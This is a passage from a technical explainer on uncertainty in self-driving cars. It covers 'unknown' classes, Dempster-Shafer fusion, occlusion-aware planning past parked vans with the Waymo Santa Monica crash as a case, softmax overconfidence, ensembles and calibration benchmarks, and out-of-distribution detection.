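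More measurements make this worse. If ten independent camera frames all have the likelihoods in the table, the probability of "car" rises to 99.97%. Whatever makes the object look odd in one frame usually does so in the next, so real frames are not independent. A filter that treats them as independent will still become just as certain.

The obvious remedy is to add an "unknown" class, but its probability depends on how often unknown objects produce measurements like these, which nobody has measured. An engineer has to choose a value for this likelihood. If the class has a prior of 0.01 and the other priors are multiplied by 0.99 to make room, a likelihood of 0.05 gives "unknown" a probability of 38%, and a likelihood of 0.5 gives it 86%. A likelihood of 0.05 would be right if unknown objects produced each of 20 kinds of reading equally often, and 0.5 would be right if half of them produced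 this kind. A fleet could use the Good-Turing estimate to get a rough prior for new types, but the estimate gives no information about what they will look like.

The exact likelihood under "unknown" matters less once the software has several frames. At 0.05, a second independent frame raises the probability of "unknown" from 38% to 97%. But this likelihood also determines how many false alarms the software raises. If an ordinary car at dusk produces measurements with a likelihood of 0.02 under "car", the software would rate "unknown" as more probable than "car" after five frames with the likelihood under "unknown" set to 0.05, and after two with it set to 0.5.

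An "unknown" class also helps only if the later stages respond sensibly to it. The later stages of Uber's system did not when the software labelled the woman "other".

### Holding back belief

Dempster-Shafer evidence theory allows software to leave part of its belief uncommitted. For each grid cell, the software divides a total of 1 into three masses: "full", "empty", and "full or empty", which represents uncertainty about which is true. A cell that no sensor has reached has a mass of 1 on "full or empty". *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2020) uses that mass to distinguish cells that a neural network has only estimated from those that a sensor has verified.

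Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. For example, a laser might assign a cell a mass of 0.6 for "full" and 0.4 for "don't know", while a camera assigns it 0.5 for "empty" and 0.5 for "don't know".

| | Calculation | Product | Divided by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Empty | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Don't know | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Conflict | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | discarded |

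The cell can't be both full and empty, so the rule discards the conflicting 0.3 and scales up the rest. When the planner needs a single probability, the software usually splits the "don't know" share equally between full and empty, which gives a 57% chance that the cell is full.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between sources, which can give absurd results, as Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Suppose a camera assigns an object 0.99 for "pedestrian" and 0.01 for "plastic bag", and a radar assigns it 0.99 for "car" and 0.01 for "plastic bag". The two sensors overlap only on "plastic bag", so the rule gives it a mass of 1. The vehicle would then treat the object as certainly a bag, the one harmless explanation, even though both sensors rated that very unlikely.

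Yager's 1987 rule moves the conflicting mass to "don't know", so the bag gets 0.0001 and "don't know" gets 0.9999. Engineers can also keep Dempster's rule but allow for sensor error, though they have to choose how much. If they assign 10% of each sensor's belief to "don't know", the result is about 47% for a pedestrian, 47% for a car and 1% for a bag. This suggests that the real mistake was to trust both sensors completely. Ordinary probability would also give the bag 100% if all three objects had equal priors and the same numbers served as likelihoods.

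Reported advantages for evidence theory on robots may come partly from unequal settings. Berlenko and Krinkin found that mismatched sensor settings alone could change which method mapped boundaries more sharply, from a 12% advantage for evidence theory to a 22% advantage for ordinary probability. They then matched the settings so that a single reading had the same effect under both methods, and compared the methods in simulation and on laser recordings from two buildings. Ordinary probability did slightly better, by 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1, and the robots' planned routes were practically the same. When the settings were matched in a different way, evidence theory did better on some measures.

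The paper does not test what a planner could gain by using the "don't know" mass directly, but it proves that this mass shrinks with every informative reading, even when readings conflict. The mass therefore shows where a robot has not looked, but not whether the robot is looking at something strange. "Car, cyclist or pedestrian, don't know which" also covers only those three classes unless the engineers add "none of these".

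### Choosing a speed past a parked van

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a decision in which some facts are hidden. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of each action's results, the probabilities of each observation, and the penalties for bad outcomes. The car chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty, which is the sum of the penalties for all outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability under the current belief. The calculation includes later decisions, so moving sideways just to get a better view can be worthwhile.

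With a chance constraint, the car chooses the best plan whose probability of collision is below a set limit, such as one in a million.

Suppose a van is parked at the kerb and a pedestrian may step out from behind it, equally likely at any distance up to 20 metres ahead of the car. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 4, 8 or 12 metres per second (9, 18 or 27 mph) needs 3, 8 or 15 metres to stop, so it would hit 15%, 40% or 75% of the pedestrians who step out. Driving the 48-metre stretch past the van takes 12, 6 or 4 seconds at those speeds. Assume that a collision is as bad as a million seconds of delay.

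| Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Expected cost at 4, 8 and 12 m/s | Cheapest speed | Top speed under a one-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.2, 6.4, 4.8 | 12 m/s | no restriction |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13.5, 10, 11.5 | 8 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27, 46, 79 | 4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

In the middle row, for example, the expected cost at 8 metres per second is 6 + 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.4 = 10.

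The POMDP needs a numerical penalty for a collision, which people may find distasteful to set or impossible to agree on. The chance constraint needs no such penalty, but it does not account for delay, so in the last row the car takes two minutes to pass one van. A real car could speed up once it had seen behind the van, but a strict risk limit can still bring it to a halt. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, accept a small risk because a car that allowed none might be unable to move until it had observed the whole hidden area.

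Both methods depend heavily on the chance that somebody is there. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica as she crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Each of these clues should raise the estimated chance of a hidden child.

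Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is a reasonable argument about reactions, but it doesn't address whether the car should have been going slower beforehand. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped it from about 16. If this rough calculation is right, a slightly lower speed would have avoided the collision.

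### The cost of computing

A POMDP's search tree becomes enormous because the car has to consider what it might observe after each action and what it would then do. With five actions and five possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 25, which gives about 95 trillion after ten steps, and the car has perhaps a tenth of a second to decide.

Practical solvers therefore sample only some of the possible futures. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) warns that sampling handles rare events poorly. If a pedestrian steps out in one future in 10,000 and the solver samples 1,000 futures, there is about a 90% chance that none will include the pedestrian. The car would then plan as if nobody were behind the van. Engineers can correct this with importance sampling, but only for rare events they have anticipated.

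Wang and colleagues estimate the risk by simulating many journeys in which the car drives normally until a pedestrian is visible and then brakes hard. Developers can run these simulations in advance for many positions and speeds, so the method requires little computing on the road. The planner then limits how fast the car uses up its safety margin. If the limit is 1% and the current risk is 0.4%, the planner might let the risk rise by at most 0.06 percentage points per second, a tenth of the remaining margin. But checking a limit of one in a million by simulation alone would take about three million runs without a collision for each starting position and speed, by the same arithmetic as RAND's 275 million miles.

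### When one in a million is wrong

Planners calculate the probability of a collision from a model of the errors in the car's measurements and forecasts. Exact calculation is intractable in almost all applications, according to *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), so planners simplify. Many assume Gaussian errors. One example is the planner in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018), which lets the user choose the permitted chance of failure.

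Suppose the error in a car's estimate of a cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 20 centimetres. Under a Gaussian model, the chance of an error of more than 95 centimetres towards the car is one in a million, so the car passes with a 95-centimetre gap. Now suppose that one measurement in a thousand comes from a bad reflection, with a typical error of 1 metre. The chance of an error larger than the gap is then 0.001 × 0.17, or about 170 in a million.

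The standard deviation rises by only about 1%, from 20 to 20.2 centimetres, so an engineer who checked only that number would miss the change. The tail of the error distribution determines the risk, and it is the part with the least data. The two Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup predicted the wrong kind of movement, which is a bigger problem than noise. If a forecast is wrong in that way once in 10,000 encounters, a limit of one in a million offers little protection, however accurately the software calculates the rest.

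A Gaussian error model can also make a planner too cautious. In *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Gaussian Noise Distributions* (2019), a robot arm's planner rejected a narrow passage because the Gaussian model gave even very large errors some probability. With a model that limited the size of errors, the planner accepted the passage at a collision probability below 5%.

Engineers also have to apply the risk limit to the whole path. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* criticises planners that limit the risk at each position separately. A path with 50 positions and a 1% risk at each could have a total risk of up to 50%. *Chance-Constrained Motion Planning using Modeled Distance-to-Collision Functions* (2021) adds that earlier planners checked separate points without guaranteeing that the path between them was clear.

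### Tests with hidden road users

Nyberg and colleagues list three Waymo collisions that happened before the one in Santa Monica. In these, a bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist and an SUV hid a left-turning vehicle. Their planner works out everywhere a hidden road user who obeys traffic rules could be, without estimating how likely it is that one is there. It always keeps a safe stop available, then chooses the best plan for the case where nobody appears.

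In one simulation, a car with a target speed of 15 metres per second drove towards a crest, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. One version of the planner ignored hidden traffic and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. A second version had a separate safety check, which triggered emergency braking whether or not a car was there. The full planner slowed down smoothly in advance and could stop in time. The full planner's safety guarantee assumes perfect detection of everything in view, so it would not cover an object that is visible but detected incorrectly.

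Planning for every possible hidden road user can make a car very slow. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a planner that completed simulated tasks up to 30% faster than other methods and worked in real-world experiments at junctions with blocked views. But the planner assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, so it is unsuitable for many encounters with pedestrians.

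Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, combined a particle filter with a POMDP for a pedestrian hidden beside the road. In 600 simulated runs per setting, the collision rate depended strongly on the starting belief that a pedestrian was there:

| Starting belief | Collisions | Average time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
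| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

A planner that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided in 82.2% of runs, compared with 41.3% for a planner with a fixed rule to slow down and 27.5% for a learned planner. These rates are high because the pedestrians were deliberately difficult. All five test scenarios also included a pedestrian, so a high starting belief that someone was hidden was always correct. On real streets, most parked vans hide nobody, and a car with that starting belief would often slow down unnecessarily.

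Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can fail without any sensor error. Suppose the estimated probability of a hidden pedestrian starts at 50%, and the motion model gives that pedestrian a 50% chance of coming into view each half-second. If nobody appears for two seconds, the estimate falls to 6%, even though a person could still be waiting behind the van. In one simulated run, the estimate fell to zero, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The solution was to return each hidden particle to its starting position for as long as the car could not see that position.

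The planner also simulated some pedestrians suddenly surging forward, reversing or freezing. Raising their share from zero to 80% cut collisions from 9.5% to 2.3%. However, the test pedestrians made much the same movements, so this is weaker evidence about behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. Each decision took 18 milliseconds on a graphics processor with 100 particles and 100 candidate plans, and 89 milliseconds with 500 particles and 400 plans. Both are fast enough for ten decisions a second, but these timings cover only one pedestrian and one obstacle.

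Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recordings of real traffic because replaying 33,648 recordings unchanged had produced only three suitable conflicts. For each new encounter, they searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. An encounter required only a quick reaction if a manoeuvre worked after the hidden road user came into view, and anticipation if one worked only with an earlier view.

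In 644 tests with several planners, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5% as the time between first sight and possible contact increased. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when it had more warning. Training LatentDriver on the successful manoeuvres cut its collision rate by 54.8 percentage points in new tests where a quick reaction was enough. But it also drove more slowly when nobody was hidden, covering an average of 12.7 metres less over eight seconds.

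## Learned estimates of uncertainty

Filters and planners need probabilities as inputs, and in a modern car many of these come from neural networks. When a network labels an object "pedestrian, 91%", the 91% is the output of a formula called softmax. If the object is unlike anything in the training data, that number can be far higher than the actual chance that the label is right.

### Why softmax confidence can mislead

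A network that classifies objects computes a raw score for each class. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With scores of 4 for "car", 1 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian", the results before division are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so "car" gets 91%. Scores of −96, −99 and −99 would also give 91%, because only the gaps between scores matter. Like a Bayes filter without an "unknown" class, softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even when all of them fit the object badly.

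Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this confidence can even rise as inputs become stranger. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The argument has four steps:

1. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input.
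2. A straight line that starts at the origin and runs outward eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate. In almost any direction, one class gains on all the others, so its lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax converts a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. Doubling the scores in the example above doubles the lead from 3 to 6 and raises "car" from 91% to 99.5%.

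Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, but their experiments found a milder version of the problem. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those classes and 80% on photographs of house numbers.

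Training the network to give low confidence on random noise lowered its confidence on house numbers to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But its confidence on photographs of other kinds of object stayed at 76%. This is discouraging because a car is more likely to meet a strange object in an ordinary scene than anything resembling noise.

### Predicting the size of the error

A network that forecasts where a cyclist will be can output a typical error, σ, along with the position. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal popularised this approach in computer vision in 2017. Nobody has to label the training examples with the right σ, because the training program minimises

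error²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

Suppose the forecast is off by 2 metres. The penalty is 7.3 if the network gave a σ of 0.5 metres, 1.2 if it gave 2 metres, and 2.3 if it gave 10. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the network's errors, so the network can learn to give a larger σ for distant or half-hidden cyclists than for near ones.

This method estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, and adds almost no computation. But the network learns σ from its errors on the training data. If that data contains no towed vehicles, the network has no errors on them to learn from, and σ for a pickup towed backwards may be as small as for any other pickup.

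### Asking several networks

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train perhaps five networks separately, usually with the same design and data but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The training data pushes the networks towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but their answers may differ on unfamiliar ones.

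Suppose three networks forecast how far a pedestrian will be from the kerb in two seconds. They predict 1, 2 and 6 metres, each with a σ of 1 metre. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the usual way to combine such forecasts:

- The combined prediction is the average, 3 metres.
- The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, which is 1.
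- The epistemic part is the variance of the three predictions, (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or 4.7.
- The total variance is 5.7, so the typical error is about 2.4 metres.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. During training, engineers often switch off a random share of the network's units at each step so that it does not depend on any one of them. They normally stop this switching before using the network. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same image through the network several times, so that each run uses a slightly different network. If ten runs all score "pedestrian" between 0.88 and 0.93, the estimate is stable, while a range from 0.2 to 0.9 suggests that it depends on which units were on.

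Five networks need five times the computing and storage of one, while ten dropout runs need ten times the computing but no extra storage. A sub-ensemble needs less computing and storage than a full ensemble because it shares most of the network and duplicates only the last part. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports another lightweight variant for object detection that performs about as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

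### Evidence counts and single-pass methods

An evidential network produces its estimate in one run. It outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each class instead of a probability. The software adds 1 to each amount, then sums the results to get S. Each class's probability is its result divided by S, and the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by S.

| Evidence for car, cyclist, pedestrian | S | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
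|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 27 | 30 | 3%, 3%, 93% | 0.1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 33% each | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 33% each | 1 |

The last two rows give the same probabilities, but the network has plenty of conflicting evidence in one and no evidence in the other. An ordinary softmax output does not show this difference. However, the network learns how much evidence to assign only from its training data, and the formula does not force the evidence to be zero for an unfamiliar object.

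Other single-pass methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that an older type of network, which computes its scores from the distance to stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from every example. The overconfidence of ReLU networks therefore comes from their design. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process, a modern method, limits how much a network can distort distances between inputs and adds a last layer whose variance grows with distance from the training data. According to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Pustynnikov and Eremeev applied it to traffic forecasts in 2021.

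### Splitting total uncertainty in two

For a choice between classes, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. With two options it runs from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average prediction. It is the sum of the average entropy of the members' predictions, usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, and a remainder that measures how much the members disagree, usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

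| Five members' probabilities for "pedestrian" | Total (bits) | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the top row, the average probability is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 0.47, 0.72, 0.72 and 1, which average 0.68. The remaining 0.32 comes from disagreement between members. In the middle row, the members all give probabilities near 0.5, as they might for a blurred shape in the distance. On the usual interpretation, more training data could reduce the uncertainty in the top row but not in the middle one. In the bottom row, the average entropy and the disagreement are both small, and they would be just as small if the object were a statue.

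### Checking and correcting confidence

To measure calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose one bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. Another has 400 predictions with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

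Estimates can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 30% of objects are pedestrians, software that gives every object a 30% chance of being a pedestrian is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell a pedestrian from a bin. Rare classes also have little effect on the error because it is averaged over all predictions. If a type of object makes up one prediction in 10,000, the software can be badly overconfident about it and add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error.

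The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the scores of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and "car" falls from 91% to 69%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on data held back from training.

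That data normally resembles the training data, so the correction does not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the software gives many objects a score of 69% and is right about 69% of them on clear days. In heavy rain, its accuracy on objects with the same score might fall to 45%, but it would still report 69% because the temperature is fixed. The correction also cannot undo the effect that Hein and colleagues proved, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by 2.

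### The 2019 comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. The team trained networks on photographs, handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on advertisements. For the photographs, they tested each network on 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The right answer was still one of the classes, so an ideal network would have lowered its confidence as its accuracy fell.

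Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion got stronger. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). The "upper quartile" is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
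|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles did best overall, and their advantage was largest under severe distortion. Five members were enough for most of the gain. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 9.7 points to 11.3.

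Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that belonged to none of the classes. They gave images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still produced highly confident predictions. These results were less encouraging than those for blurred images, and this test is closer than blur to the problem a car faces with a rare object.

### Newer tests on driving data

The ranking from 2019 has not held up well in recent driving tests. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) took SAM2, a large vision model already trained on a huge collection of images, and trained it further to label every pixel of a street photograph as road, person, car and so on. They then tested it on clear street scenes and on similar scenes with artificial rain or fog. "Augmentation" in the table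 means comparing one network's outputs for flipped and resized copies of the same image.

| Method | Calibration error, clear | Rain | Fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 59 ms |
| Augmentation | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble of ten | 0.7 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 5.0 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 73 ms |

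The sub-ensemble had the lowest error on clear streets but the second-highest in rain, so a developer who chose it for its results on clear streets would have chosen badly for rain. It may have done poorly in rain because its members share most of their network, so any distortion in the shared part affects them all. Augmentation was best in rain but worse than plain softmax in fog. Monte Carlo dropout was also slow. It took 656 milliseconds even on a data-centre processor, and a car at 45 mph travels 13 metres in that time.

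Networks' outputs are harder to combine when they locate objects in three dimensions than when they label pixels. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based detector on city driving recordings. It compared the share of objects whose true position should have fallen inside the predicted range with the share that did. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for a network that predicted its own variance, 28.9 for an ensemble of six, and 35.9 for Monte Carlo dropout. Much of the ensemble's error arose when software matched boxes from the six networks, because it often treated neighbouring traffic cones or barriers as the same object. The result is therefore mostly evidence against ensembles in crowded scenes, where matching is difficult, rather than against using disagreement between networks to estimate uncertainty.

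Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested corrections to the detector's confidence in its labels. The best standard correction, a flexible curve fitted separately for each class, cut the calibration error from 8.6 to 3.0 points on ordinary recordings. On corrupted recordings, it cut the error from 13.0 to 7.4 points, which is still more than twice the corrected error on ordinary recordings.

Their own method adjusts the correction by how familiar each object looks. An object counts as more familiar if the detector's internal description of it lies in a region where correctly detected training objects are common. This reduced the error on corrupted recordings only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.2. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

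Forecasts of movement have similar problems. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), calibration was generally worse on scenes left out of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that ensembles' ranges, meant to contain 95% of true positions, contained far fewer. These ensembles measured only the disagreement among their models and ignored noise, so their ranges would have been too narrow even if that disagreement had been exactly right.

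Vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into robot actions, need a different kind of uncertainty estimate because a task takes many steps. If each of ten actions has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Research on this is recent and includes *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026).

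### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble gives no warning if its members all make the same mistake. For example, five networks trained on the same recordings of ordinary traffic could all wrongly forecast that a pickup towed backwards at an angle will leave the lane. Their forecasts would barely differ, so the car would treat them as reliable.

If each of an ensemble's five members is wrong about 10% of odd objects and their mistakes are independent, all five are wrong about one object in 100,000. If the mistakes come entirely from gaps in the shared data, all five are wrong about one in ten. Real ensembles fall between these extremes, and developers can measure where. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) compares the members in pairs and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Five members form ten pairs, so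 three images give 30 comparisons. If both members give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, the "average wrong agreement" is 0.4. Developers need the right answers to run this check, so they can use it on recordings but not while a car is driving.

Different random starting values may add little variety to an ensemble. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested this with language models that grade other models' answers. Two graders trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Grading is very different from driving, but the cause may apply to cars too. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains that networks fine-tuned from one large pretrained model tend to settle on similar solutions. Ovadia and colleagues trained their image networks from scratch, so their results may overstate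 how well the ensembles that developers build today work.

Varying the design of an ensemble's members helps somewhat. In the highway study, an ensemble whose members had slightly different architectures had an average position error of 0.58, compared with 0.65 when the architectures were identical. Developers can also train members on data from different sensors or cities. These methods still leave the ensemble without training examples of events nobody has recorded, such as a pickup being towed.

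### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be measured separately?

Several researchers now doubt that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measure those two things separately. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points to systematic errors. If a network consistently misjudges cyclists on hills and learns to predict variance from those errors, it will count them as noise. The other networks in the ensemble may make the same errors, so disagreement stays low. The aleatoric estimate is then too high and the epistemic one too low, even though better data or a better model would correct the errors.

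*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard measure of it. Kendall and Gal defined it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". If a developer records only dry roads and wants to know how a car handles on ice, a million more dry recordings may leave the question open, while one drive on ice could answer it. The standard measure counts this doubt as epistemic because it concerns a fact the model lacks, but the definition excludes it because more data of the same kind will never remove it.

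Young accepts that some other data would remove the uncertainty, but then an estimate of epistemic uncertainty has to come with a statement of which data would help. Otherwise, a developer may take "high epistemic uncertainty" to mean "record more of the same" and spend money on more data from dry roads.

Young also tested whether disagreement measures this missing knowledge. He built an artificial problem in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits no matter how much training data there was, and trained eight small networks on it. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The missing fact was still unknown, but the networks had all learned to give the same hedged answer.

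In a simple linear model, he found the opposite problem. When many solutions fit the data, disagreement depended on the size of the random starting values. Doubling those values quadrupled the variance with the same data. Real ensembles probably fall between these two extremes, so their disagreement partly reflects how engineers trained the networks.

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates were also hard to separate in experiments with real images. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes results in which aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at picking out unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic estimates were also about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers would disagree, even though such disagreement ought to be a matter of noise.

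### Is a ranking enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a car only needs to know which of its predictions are most likely to be wrong, so that it can be more careful with those, and that this doesn't require a clean split between the two kinds of uncertainty. In Young's experiment, the split failed, but each of the eight networks ended up near 50%, which was the right answer given what the data could reveal. The total uncertainty was therefore close to its maximum, and a car designed to slow down when the total was high would have done so. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes a similar approach, defining uncertainty by the losses an action might bring, because two categories are too few for everything people want from them.

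The tests in artificial rain and fog support this reply. Landgraf and colleagues measured the share of wrongly labelled pixels whose uncertainty was above the median for their image. Chance would give 50%. The sub-ensemble scored 92% on clear streets, 83% in rain and 89% in fog. Its calibration error rose tenfold in rain, but its uncertainty ranking was still useful. Plain softmax scored 76%, 81% and 80%, so even the simplest method ranked errors fairly well. The sub-ensemble's advantage nearly disappeared in rain. The evidential network scored 51% on clear streets, no better than chance.

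*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, also offers some support from medicine. Disagreement among three networks rose when the researchers corrupted the scans, but a single network's confidence did not reveal the corruption. The disagreement was small throughout, so only its rise was informative. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a network directly for ranking, using images generated so that the network's uncertainty no longer tracks its errors.

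A ranking still needs a cutoff before a planner can act on it. If rain raises the uncertainty of everything in view, a cutoff chosen on dry days may flag all of it. Rankings can also fail on the most unusual inputs. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025) tested networks that estimate a camera's position from its images. Estimated uncertainty rose with small errors but became insensitive to larger ones, in tests where the typical error exceeded 20 metres.

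Ranking by uncertainty also misses mistakes that every network makes confidently. In rain, 17% of the sub-ensemble's wrong pixels were in the half of the image where it was more certain. If five networks all predicted that a towed pickup would leave the lane, the pickup would be ranked with ordinary traffic.

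## Detecting unfamiliar objects and scenes

Out-of-distribution detectors find unfamiliar inputs more directly than measuring disagreement within an ensemble does. They score each input by how much it differs from the training data and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A detector can score single pixels, whole objects or an entire scene. Much of the research on road scenes uses pixel scores, because the planner can use a map of unusual pixels to locate the problem.

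Road debris is a typical target. It contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class, such as a sofa in the lane (semantic shift), or because a known class looks different, such as a pedestrian in fog (covariate shift). Flagging the sofa as unfamiliar is the best the software can do, because none of its known labels fit. The car should still recognise the pedestrian, so a detector that only flags her as unfamiliar is of limited use.

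### How detectors score an input

The simplest detectors reuse the classifier's output. One flags an object when its highest softmax probability is low, and another when its highest raw score is low. Raw scores retain their overall size, which softmax discards. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested such detectors on 14 image classifiers. The detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones.

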